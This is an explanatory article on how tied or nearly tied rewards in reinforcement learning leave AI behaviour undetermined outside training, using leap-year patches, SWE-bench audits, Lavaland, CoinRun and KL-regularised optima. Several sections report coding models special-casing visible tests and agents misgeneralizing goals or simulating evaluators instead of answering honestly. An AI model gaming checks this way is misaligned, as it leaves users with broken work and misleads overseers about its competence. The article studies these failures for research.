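# Tie-breaking and near-equal rewards as hidden sources of out-of-distribution divergence

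## What is a reward tie, and how can it hide a difference in behaviour?

In reinforcement learning, developers train an AI system by giving its behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and an algorithm makes highly scored behaviour more likely. A reward tie occurs when two actions, two outputs or two whole systems receive the same reward. Ties are common because a reward measures only some of the things its designers care about, and often measures them coarsely. A tie may be harmless while conditions stay as they were in training, but options that always scored alike can have very different results when conditions change.

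Training adjusts the policy, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, defines as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. Lambert gives a thermostat as an example. The state is the room's temperature, the actions are heater on and heater off, and the reward is 1 when the temperature is within 2°F of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. Holding the room at 69°F and holding it at 71°F are tied because they earn the same reward, although 71°F takes more fuel. If the designers care about fuel, then fuel use is part of an action's true value, meaning how good the action is by their own standard, whether or not the reward measures it. For a language model, the state is a prompt and the action is usually the complete response.

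### Two patches with the same reward

Suppose a calendar program wrongly gives February 28 days in every year. A coding model receives the bug report and writes a patch. An automatic checker then tests the length of February in 2020, 2023 and 2024, and gives reward 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

Patch A adds the calendar's leap-year rule. Patch B adds a line that returns 29 if the year is 2020 or 2024. Both pass every test and earn a reward of 1. For February 2028, patch A returns 29 days and patch B returns 28.

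Moving from the tested years to 2028 is a small example of distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those in use. Situations outside the training range are called out of distribution, and patch B works only inside that range.

Training cannot distinguish between the two. Group Relative Policy Optimization, a common algorithm, samples several attempts at the same task and computes an advantage for each, which is the attempt's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Attempts with a positive advantage become more likely. In a group of four containing patch A, patch B and two failing patches, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so A and B each have an advantage of +1 and the failures each have −1. The algorithm therefore reinforces the special case exactly as much as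 the real repair. If all four attempts pass, every advantage is zero under the definitions in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), and the group provides no signal.

Software engineers call patch B an overfitting patch, which *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) defines as one that passes all available tests but is still incorrect because those tests are limited. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, lists the same trick as "input special-casing" and recommends changing the special-cased input slightly to expose it. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) starts from the fact that an incorrect patch must behave differently from the correct one in some scenario, but finding that scenario before a user does is difficult.

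Real cases are usually less blatant than patch B. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes one from Django, a framework for building websites. The task involved handing a database password to another program through a channel that accepts only text. The maintainers' fix converts the password to text first. The original test used only text passwords, so 25 patches without the conversion passed it, but they failed a new test with a non-text password. These patches need not involve cheating, since they omit a step that no test required. Yu and colleagues strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and reran 11,041 previously passing patches from 30 leading coding agents. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%).

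Better models have not removed the problem. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 500 issues, and its patches passed the hidden tests on 85.0% of them. An auditing model then searched for new tests that each patch would fail and the maintainers' own fix would pass. Only 58.2% of the issues still counted as solved, so nearly a third of the passing patches had failed a new test. Such a failure is good evidence of a fault but not proof, because a bug report can leave some behaviour unspecified. Both studies examine benchmarks rather than training runs, but developers train on the same kind of check. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026) describes the pass/fail result of a test suite as the reward widely regarded in the field as most reliable for such tasks.

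### Reward models and near-ties

Many tasks have no test to run. Nobody can execute a letter of condolence. For such tasks developers train a reward model, which learns from comparisons made by people or by other AI systems and then gives any new answer a score. The usual design rests on the Bradley-Terry model, which makes the chance of preferring one answer a logistic function of the reward gap, the difference between the two scores:

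P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers and r is the reward. If the rewards are exactly tied, each answer has a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 0.1 raises the probability for the higher-reward answer to 52.5%, a gap of 1 raises it to 73% and a gap of 3 to 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as the model allows.

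This formula uses only the gap between two scores, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, as Lambert points out. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds that the constant can differ from prompt to prompt without changing the fit. A score of 4.2 therefore means nothing on its own, and a tie is meaningful only between two answers to the same prompt.

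A learned score with many decimal places seldom produces an exact tie, but it does produce near-ties. One way to decide whether two scores are nearly tied is to compare the gap between them with the reward model's error. Suppose that answer 1 deserves a score 0.1 higher than answer 2, and that the model's score for each answer has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The model will then rank the two answers the wrong way round about 44% of the time. If the standard deviation is 0.01, it will almost never do so. A gap of 0.1 is therefore reliable evidence of a difference in quality only with the smaller error.

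*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven right answers and many wrong ones. Part of the score depends on whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored right answers. By this measure, a reward model may score "red" and "green" slightly differently, as long as it scores both above "brown" by a larger margin.

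The other yardstick is the strength of optimisation. Developers normally start reinforcement learning from a model that already works, the reference policy, and charge the new policy for moving away from it:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the trained policy π have moved from those of the reference policy π_ref, and the coefficient β sets how heavily this change is penalised. A large β keeps the model near its starting point, while a small β lets it move further to increase reward. At the optimum, the effect of a reward gap depends on the gap divided by β, so a gap of 0.1 has a slight effect when β is 1 and an overwhelming one when β is 0.01.

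These measures can give different results. A reward gap can be far too small to indicate a difference in quality and still be large enough to change the policy. Training then turns the reward model's noise into a firm preference.

### Three kinds of tie

Equal reward can mean three different things, and evidence about one of them does not automatically carry over to the others.

Some options tie because they are equal in true value. "Red" and "green" are equally good answers to a request to name a colour of the rainbow, and two patches that differ only in the name of a variable are equally good repairs. A reward model should score such options about equally. Malik and colleagues note that a large reward gap between correct answers trains a policy to produce less varied answers. Research on near-equal answers in preference data, and on deliberately training with tied pairs, mostly concerns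 ties of this kind.

Other options, like patches A and B, have equal reward but different true value because the reward leaves out something that matters. Adding several scores together can also produce this kind of tie, when a gain on one objective offsets a loss on another. Studies of what breaks ties during training, of rewards with several objectives, and of audits before deployment are mainly relevant to these ties.

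Finally, whole reward models or whole policies can fit the training data equally well. When many different models also do equally well on held-out tests, this is called underspecification. Eisenstein and colleagues trained sets of 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. Within each set, the standard deviation of accuracy on familiar data was between 0.3 and 1.2 percentage points, yet the models' scores diverged on outputs unlike those in the training data. Reinforcement learning itself produced some of these unfamiliar outputs, because a policy that changes to earn more reward starts to produce answers unlike the ones people had compared. Research on models retrained with new seeds, and on ensembles (groups of models whose scores developers combine or compare), concerns this kind of tie.

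Ties between whole models can hide more than ties between single actions. Two models may each solve 60 of 100 training tasks but share only 20 solved tasks. They earn the same average reward, although their rewards differ on 80 tasks.

Whether a tie in reward is also a tie in true value depends on the conditions of use. A third patch for the calendar program might treat every year divisible by four as a leap year. It would agree with patch A from 1901 to 2099 but wrongly treat 2100 as a leap year. The two patches are equal in true value if the program handles this week's appointments, but equal only in reward if it calculates hundred-year leases.

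### Where ties come from, and when they do harm

The common sources are these:

- Pass/fail rewards. All passing patches tie at 1. All failing ones tie at 0, even when, as Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, observe, one attempt located the relevant code and another achieved little.
- Coarse rubrics. A judge that works from screenshots and source code cannot reliably check how a web page behaves in use, according to the Qwen Team, so a page with a broken drop-down menu can score as well as a working one.
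- Clipped or saturated scores. Once an answer reaches the top of the scale, further improvement earns nothing.
- Unmeasured side effects. Tests look at the finished code and ignore how the model arrived at it, so copying the original fix from the internet can earn the same 1 as debugging the program.
- Features that never varied in training. No test in the Django case used a non-text password, so the reward carried no information about handling one.

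Failed attempts that tie at a reward of 0 can still differ in ways that training can use. Wu and colleagues had a coding model compare its own failed attempts at the same task, and gave the better ones a bonus too small to lift any failure above a success. On SWE-bench Verified, the average accuracy of the open-weight model Qwen3-14B rose from 32.1% with plain pass/fail training to 34.7% with the bonus. Random bonuses within the same range did not reproduce the gain. The improvement is modest, and the model was given the correct fix when comparing attempts, so some of the extra information came from outside the attempts.

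A tie does harm only when the options differ in true value under the new conditions and something makes the model choose the worse one. If the calendar program goes out of service before 2028, patch B does no harm. The tie is also mostly harmless if earlier training has left the model much more likely to write general rules than lists of special years, because the model will then usually submit patch A, although the reward never favoured it. In an exact tie the reward favours neither option, so any preference for the worse one must come from something else.

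Models do produce patches like B. When the Qwen Team checked a coding model's attempts at its training tasks for a list of suspect behaviours, overfitting to visible tests was the most frequent. Those attempts passed the full check less often than average, which suggests that special-casing was so common for some reason other than the reward it earned.

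## When do equal rewards in training leave behaviour elsewhere undetermined?

Patches A and B of the calendar program earn equal rewards on every tested year but behave differently in 2028. How much a tie like this can matter depends on how much performance in use varies across all the policies that training would accept.

Write J_train(π) for the average total reward that a policy π earns in training, and J_use(π) for its average true value under the conditions of use. The epsilon-optimal set contains every policy whose training return is within ε of the best:

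Π_ε = {π : J_train(π) ≥ max J_train − ε}

The deployment spread is the gap between the best and the worst member of that set in use:

Spread(ε) = max J_use(π) − min J_use(π), with π ranging over Π_ε

If ε is 0, the set includes only exact ties. A positive ε also includes near-ties, which is realistic because training usually stops a little short of the optimum. The spread describes what training permits but does not predict which member of the set training will produce.

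Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) measured part of such a spread for a simulated taxi in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. They trained 100 neural networks, differing only in random seed, to imitate an optimal driver that completes five jobs without running out of fuel. Using formal verification, they found that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished. They then tested five of these 82 on more jobs. With six jobs, the probability of finishing ranged from 0.5 to 1. With seven it ranged from 0 to 1, and with nine none of the five ever finished, although an optimal driver can complete ten. These results give only a lower bound on the spread, because only five networks were tested. The five were also more alike than equal reward requires, since they had made the same moves in the same places on the original task.

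### Lava that never appeared in training

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for reaching a target, and loses 1 point for each dirt cell it crosses and 2 for each grass cell. The training maps contain nothing else. With a weight w for lava, the reward for a path is:

R = 10 − (dirt cells) − 2 × (grass cells) + w × (lava cells)

No training path crosses a lava cell, so the last term is zero whatever w is. Weights of 0, −100 and +50 therefore fit the training data equally well, and more training on the same maps will never distinguish them.

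Suppose the robot is now on a map with two routes. The short one crosses three dirt cells and one lava cell, and the detour crosses eight dirt cells. One policy ignores lava and takes the short route. Another never crosses lava and takes the detour. The two policies are identical in training, so both belong to Π_0. In use, their total rewards differ by |5 + w|, where w is now the true value of crossing lava.

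| True lava weight | Short route | Detour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| −5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| −100 | −93 | 2 | 95 |

If lava is harmless, the cautious policy is the worse of the two. The full spread is at least as large as these gaps, because Π_0 also contains policies that behave arbitrarily once lava is in view, such as by pacing back and forth across it.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

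Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, begin from the same lava problem. A designer chooses a reward because it produces good behaviour in the situations she has in mind. They therefore treat the reward she writes down as evidence about what she wants, and assume that she is more likely to write a reward the better the behaviour it produces in training:

P(stated reward | true weights w*) ∝ exp(k × E[w* · φ])

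Here φ counts the features of a path, such as its dirt cells. E is the average over the paths the robot would take in training if it followed the stated reward, and k measures how good the designer is at her job. Bayes' rule combines this formula with a prior to give a posterior, a probability distribution over the true weights. In the lava example, the lava count is zero for every training path, so the lava weight drops out of the formula. The posterior for lava is therefore the same as the prior, however exact the posterior for dirt and grass becomes.

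The exact calculation would require solving a planning problem for every reward the designer could have written, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other treats the behaviour that the stated reward produces as demonstrations and applies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour.

Uncertainty alone does not keep the robot off the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward plans with the mean weight. If the prior for lava is centred on zero, the short route scores 7 and the detour scores 2, so the robot drives through the lava. The researchers had the robot draw samples from the posterior and plan for the worst of them. With sampled lava weights of −100, 0 and +50, the short route is worth −93 at worst and the detour is worth 2, so the robot takes the detour. Worst-case planning needs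 a reference point, because adding a constant to a feature can change which option looks worst. The average feature counts from training worked best as the reference point.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test map was 5% lava. In one version the lava was simply new. In another, two sensors agreed about the terrain throughout training, but in the test lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than robots that took the stated reward literally. This was still true when the robot saw only 50 raw measurements per cell and had no lava indicator. All methods did worse when a classifier first assigned each cell to a familiar terrain, because it could label a lava cell as the target before any reward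 was calculated.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such a cautious robot would also avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. In the first row of the table, it would needlessly lose five points. The method also needs a prior that includes something close to the true reward. They expected the posterior to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designer. In the example, a single question about lava would settle which route to take.

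### What behaviour and preferences reveal

Many systems learn their reward from data instead of receiving it from a designer. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which rewards would remain possible after an unlimited amount of data. Two rewards are indistinguishable if they would generate the same data. That ambiguity is harmless for a given purpose if all the indistinguishable rewards lead to the same result. Four changes to a reward matter most:

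- Scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
- Potential shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′. Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount factor, which reduces the weight of later rewards. Over a whole path the additions cancel except at the ends.
- Redistribution raises the reward for one possible outcome of an action and lowers it for another, leaving the action's average reward unchanged.
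- Masking changes the reward for transitions that cannot occur in training.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| The full set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| The policy of a demonstrator who makes costly mistakes less often | Potential shaping and redistribution |
| Noisy comparisons between any two fragments of paths | Rewards for impossible transitions |
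| Error-free comparisons between fragments | Scale and rewards for impossible transitions, and in some environments more |

Noisy comparisons reveal more about rewards than error-free ones, which show only which option has the higher reward. Under a Bradley-Terry type of model, the frequency of mistakes also shows how large the gap is. This advantage depends on the noise having exactly the assumed form, and the noise in human judgements seldom does.

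Scaling and potential shaping never change which policies are best, even in a new environment, provided the discount factor stays the same. Masking, as in the lava example, and redistribution leave the best policies unchanged only while the dynamics (the probabilities of what follows each action) stay the same as in training.

Redistribution of reward between outcomes is easier to overlook. Suppose an action leads to outcome A or outcome B with equal probability. One candidate reward gives 1 for either outcome, and another gives 11 for A and −9 for B. Both average 1 in training. If the dynamics change so that B follows 90% of the time, the first still averages 1, but the second averages −7. With other pairs that average 1 in training, the average after the change could be any number.

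Skalse and colleagues prove this in general. For any true reward, any two sets of dynamics and any table of target values for state-action pairs, there is a reward whose average over next states matches the true reward's under the first dynamics and equals the target values under the second wherever the dynamics differ. Data that redistribution does not change therefore leave the learned reward essentially unconstrained in those places. The result requires rewards that depend on the next state, because otherwise there is nothing to redistribute.

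Data from several environments can remove some of the ambiguity. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method that asks an expert for each new demonstration under the dynamics expected to be most informative. The learned reward transfers to all the available dynamics. It also transfers to unseen dynamics, up to a bias caused by whatever the demonstrations did not cover, which is another instance of the lava problem. The guarantee covers only small environments with linear rewards.

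When the training data leave part of a reward undetermined, a new agent can behave differently even in the same environment. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, froze rewards learned from preference comparisons and trained fresh agents on them. One environment had two rooms, and the true reward was for staying in the inner one. The original agents rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and some learned rewards were spuriously high there. Some fresh agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse and scored close to zero. Averaging five reward models prevented these failures. In a simulated running task, training the original agent for longer improved its own performance but made the learned reward worse for training fresh agents, probably because the comparisons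 came to contain too few examples of poor running.

### Proxies that erase distinctions without reversing any

A proxy is the reward that training actually uses in place of true value. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order to true value. A simplification is a special kind of unhackable proxy. With J for true value and Ĵ for the proxy, it meets three conditions:

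1. If J(π) < J(π′), then Ĵ(π) ≤ Ĵ(π′).
2. If J(π) = J(π′), then Ĵ(π) = Ĵ(π′).
3. For at least one pair, Ĵ(π) = Ĵ(π′) although J(π) ≠ J(π′).

A simplification may turn a strict preference into a tie, but it never reverses one. This rules out hacking, which would require a policy change that raises the proxy and lowers true value.

In their example of a cleaning robot, the true reward is 1 for cleaning the attic, 1.5 for the bedroom and 2 for the kitchen, but the proxy reward is 1 for each room.

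| Rooms cleaned | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|
| One | 1 | 1, 1.5 or 2 |
| Two | 2 | 2.5, 3 or 3.5 |
| Three | 3 | 4.5 |

Cleaning more rooms always means more true value, so the proxy cannot be hacked. A robot with a full battery cleans all three rooms and loses no true value by following the proxy. Suppose that in use the battery lasts for only one room. The three choices now tie at 1 under the proxy, and the robot may clean the attic even though the kitchen is worth twice as much. The proxy still doesn't rank a worse option above a better one, but the shift removed the option that was best by both measures, cleaning all three rooms, and left only options that the proxy scores equally.

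A small change in the true values can make a proxy this coarse rank outcomes in the wrong order. If the kitchen is worth 3, cleaning it alone is better than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which are worth 2.5 together, but the proxy gives 1 for the kitchen and 2 for the other two rooms.

Even the original example fails when policies can be random. Suppose one robot always cleans the kitchen, while another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom one time in ten. The first has a proxy score of 1 and a true value of 2, and the second has a proxy score of 1.1 and a true value of 1.15, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

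Skalse and colleagues prove a theorem about any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means some policy together with all small adjustments to its action probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on such a set and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all the policies identically, so neither can be a useful simplification of the other. Considering only good policies does not avoid this, since the theorem also covers every ε-optimal set with ε above zero.

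Under a minor condition that *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added to the original theorem, any finite set of policies allows some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Simplifications, which turn some of the true reward's preferences into ties and keep the rest, are rarer. In one environment with two states and two actions, reward functions can produce 12 rankings of the four deterministic policies. For each ranking, only one of the six pairs of policies can be tied without making the whole reward constant.

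Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that training may not find a reversal even if one exists somewhere in a large set of policies. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more practical definition, under which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets lower true reward than a chosen base policy, such as typical human driving.

A parallel theorem covers changes in dynamics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* holds the reward fixed and compares two sets of dynamics. On the same kind of policy set, if the two sets of dynamics rank policies differently at all, they rank some pair in opposite orders (again excluding dynamics under which every policy has equal value). The reversals can still be small. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, outcome probabilities differ by at most 0.001 between the two sets of dynamics, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then a policy that is better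 than another by more than about 0.1 under one set of dynamics cannot be worse by more than about 0.1 under the other, on a scale that runs to 10. With a discount factor of 0.99, the bound rises to about 10 on a scale that runs to 100, so small changes in the environment can matter much more for long tasks.

### CoinRun: a correct reward and the wrong goal

A tie can leave behaviour undetermined even when the reward is right. The standard demonstration is the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs through a level, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. The agent trained for 200 million steps on 100,000 different levels, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward.

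When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. They call this failure goal misgeneralization because the agent still jumped and dodged competently but did not pursue the intended goal.

A raw success rate can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later retraining in which the agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent collected it in 55.50%, so most of the apparent success probably came from coins that lay in the agent's path.

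Breaking the tie took few examples. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when only 2% of training levels had a randomly placed coin. The examples also did not need to cover every later condition. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level later found them everywhere.

According to *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), an agent trained on an evaluator's feedback may learn to simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly, even if every evaluation in training was correct. In that case both strategies earn the same reward in training, because they give different answers only where the evaluator would be mistaken.

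### How many distinguishing examples are enough?

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) calls a level distinguishing if a policy that pursues the proxy goal there can lose more than some amount C of true return. Suppose such levels make up a share p of training and a share q of use, and returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere loses nothing on the other training levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average training loss is at most p. If p is no larger than ε, the epsilon-optimal set contains a policy of this kind whose average return in use is more than qC below optimal. The set also contains a policy that is optimal on every level, so the deployment spread is larger than qC too.

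For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, C is 0.5 and training stops within 0.01 of the best return. The resulting policy could lose more than half of the maximum return in an environment where every level is distinguishing.

Their remedy changes the training objective to minimax regret. A policy's regret on a level is the best achievable return minus the policy's own. Training minimises the policy's largest regret across levels, while an adversary keeps selecting levels where the current policy has high regret. An agent that ignores the coin would soon face many levels with misplaced coins. Because some policy has zero regret on every level, any policy within ε of the minimax optimum has regret of at most ε on each level. The deployment spread is then at most ε for any mixture of those levels.

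The experiments used three maze games with a mouse and varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training, the mouse learned the right goal only when that share reached about 10% in two games and about 1% in the third. In the game where cheese usually lay in a corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The most flexible adversary, supplied with exact regret values, worked in all three games at every nonzero share tested.

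Developers can rarely calculate exact regret, because they rarely know the best achievable return. In the game with keys and chests, the same adversary did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret. The guarantee also assumes that the levels found in use are available during training and that the reward is correct on them. CoinRun meets both conditions, but Lavaland meets neither, because the designer never imagined lava and the stated reward gives no reliable value for it.

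### Low reward error can still mean high regret

Developers usually check a learned reward model's average error or the share of preference pairs it ranks correctly, but neither measure limits how much true value a policy can lose.

Suppose that 999 in 1,000 of the reference policy's answers have a true value of 1 and a reward of 1. The remaining one has a true value of 0, but the reward model gives it a reward of 2. The average error is only 0.002, and the model misranks about 0.2% of random pairs of answers. At the optimum, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the odds of the worthless answer by exp(1/β). Its share rises from 0.1% to 0.27% when β is 1, but to about 96% when β is 0.1, and the policy then loses nearly all its true value.

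The result fits the finding of *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) that a reward model's accuracy alone can fail to show how far optimisation will go wrong. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also proves that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can improve true reward arbitrarily slowly, because it gives the policy's current outputs almost the same score and so provides a very weak training signal.

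*STARC* (2023) introduces a family of distances between reward functions that track worst-case regret, and shows that an earlier distance, EPIC, does not bound it. Unlike EPIC, the STARC distances depend on the environment's dynamics, so a distance calculated for the training environment has to be recalculated when the dynamics change.

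## What decides which of several equally rewarded actions a model takes?

The deployment spread covers every policy that training would accept, but a developer ends up with only one of them. If patch A and patch B earn the same reward, something else determines which one the model submits. Depending on the algorithm, it may be the order of a list, the model's tendencies before training, chance during training, or a rounding error.

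### Agents that choose the highest estimated value

Value-based agents, such as the deep Q-networks (DQN) that learned to play Atari video games, estimate the total future reward of each available action and take the action with the highest estimate, called the greedy action. If several actions tie for the highest estimate, the choice depends on how the code breaks ties. The usual argmax function returns the first maximum in a list, so an agent whose actions are listed as left, right, jump will go left whenever left and right tie. A programmer can instead have the agent choose at random among the tied actions. Testers will then eventually see both actions, whereas under the fixed rule they may never see the agent go right.

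Exact ties between estimated values are rare because a neural network's estimates always contain some error. If left and right are both worth 5, the network might estimate 5.02 and 4.97, and the agent goes left until an update reverses the order.

Such reversals happen far more often than most practitioners expected. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often the greedy action changed in two agents playing 15 Atari games. In a typical DQN run, a single update changed it in about 10% of states. When the researchers asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change of that size would take, the median answer was 1,000. Over a full training run of ten million updates, the greedy action in an average state changes about a million times.

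Much of this churn brings no improvement. In Pong, the greedy action still changed in about 5% of states per update after the agent's performance had levelled off. An agent that has stopped improving can therefore keep changing its policy while its return stays about the same, so the policy the developer gets depends partly on when training stops.

Small gaps between action values explain part of the churn. When Schaul and colleagues used an algorithm that artificially widens these gaps, churn fell substantially. But most switches were between actions with different effects, and giving the agents redundant actions made little difference. Churn also fell dramatically when they replaced the deep network with a linear one. Deep networks share parameters across states, so an update on one small batch of experience also changes the outputs for states outside the batch, an effect that *Improving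 Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) studies in detail. These changes can flip a near-tie in one of those states.

### The reference policy as tie-breaker

A language model usually samples its responses. If developers train it with a KL penalty, the reference policy breaks the ties. This follows from the optimum of the training objective, which Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, derive in a few lines. Written out for a single prompt, the objective is to maximise

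Σ π(y) R(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

subject to the probabilities π(y) adding up to 1. Adding a multiplier λ for that constraint and setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero gives

R(y) − β (log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) + 1) + λ = 0

Solving for π(y) gives the optimal policy, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y) / β) / Z

For any two responses, Z cancels:

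π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, and the two responses keep the ratio they had in the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.09 to correct answer X, 0.01 to correct answer Y, and the remaining 0.90 to wrong answers. Correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0.

| β | Answer X | Answer Y | Wrong answers |
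|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| 0.5 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.04% |

X stays nine times as likely as Y at every β, but training still makes Y up to ten times as common as before, because X and Y take over the share of the failing actions. If X is the general calendar repair and Y is the patch that lists special years, the model submits that patch up to ten times as often after training.

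Even a small reward gap can greatly change the odds between two answers. If their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum multiplies the odds of the better one by exp(2), about 7.4, when β is 0.05, and by exp(10), about 22,000, when β is 0.01. At a commonly used β of 0.001, the factor exceeds 10^43, as GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

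Between these extremes, which action is more likely depends on β. Suppose Y earns 0.1 more than X. At a β of 0.05, X is still slightly more likely, because the extra reward favors Y by a factor of only 7.4, which is less than the 9 to 1 odds in favor of X. The two are equally likely when β is 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. At 0.01, Y is about 2,400 times as likely as X.

Rewarding the best of several attempts does not change the relative probabilities of tied answers at the optimum. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) derives the optimum for pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It has the same exponential form, except that β has a different effective value for each prompt. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally correct answers does not depend on β, so it is again the same as under the reference policy.

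### Rewards that make the tied answers equally likely

GX-Chen and colleagues regard the preserved ratio as a fault, because a model that almost always gives one of many good answers is less useful for creative writing or scientific discovery. Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of good answers just enough to cancel the reference policy's preference. In each batch it takes all answers whose reward reaches a threshold, picks the one with the highest reference probability as an anchor z, and gives every other good answer y the reward

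R(z) + β (log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

In the example above, X is the anchor and Y receives a bonus of β × log 9. This bonus, about 0.11 when β is 0.05, makes X and Y equally probable at the optimum.

The researchers tested this on a language model, Qwen2.5-3B, that received a reward of 1 for producing either "1" or "2" in the right format and 0 otherwise. With ordinary KL-regularised training, all but one run collapsed to a single answer. With MARA, many runs learned the format and produced both answers about equally often. The researchers also trained a small chat model on open-ended questions. The better of two MARA versions scored 1.60 on a second reward model not used in training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization). It also gave more distinct kinds of answer, 4.6 on average compared with 4.0, but a meaning-based measure of diversity did not improve.

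Giving tied answers equal probability is sensible if they have the same true value, like "red" and "green". It would be harmful for the two calendar patches. At a β of 0.1, ordinary training leaves the special-case patch at 10% of submissions, while MARA's optimum would raise it to about half.

The experiment with "1" and "2" also shows that the optimum does not fully predict the result of training. The optimum keeps the ratio between the two answers from the reference model, so the trained model would still give both unless the starting model almost never produced one of them. Yet some runs collapsed to a single answer. Most of these settled on "1", which was more likely at the start, but some settled on "2", even though the optimum never reverses which of two tied answers is more likely.

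### Infinitely many optima, and policies that cannot reach the right one

Without a KL penalty, the objective does not favour any particular mixture of tied answers. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, analyses the case where a checker gives every answer either 1 or 0. If patches A and B both pass, then always submitting A, always submitting B, and any mixture of the two all earn the maximum average reward of 1, so there are infinitely many optimal policies. Some developers leave out the penalty because they find it too restrictive for long chains of reasoning.

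Even a very small KL penalty removes this ambiguity in theory. Dymetman compares two policies π and π′ on the penalised objective J:

J(π′) − J(π) = (pass rate of π′ − pass rate of π) − β × (KL of π′ − KL of π)

If the pass rates are equal, only the second term distinguishes the policies, and the one closer to the reference scores higher. As β approaches zero, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference policy with all failing answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. In this model, X has a probability of 90% and Y has 10%.

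A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with three-symbol sequences of 0s, 1s and 2s, where a sequence is valid if its first and last symbols match. The filtered model spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences. The trained policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it can't check the third symbol against the first. With β at 0.2, it put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222, which are easy for it to represent because it only has to repeat the previous symbol. With β at 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone, even though all nine valid sequences earned the same reward.

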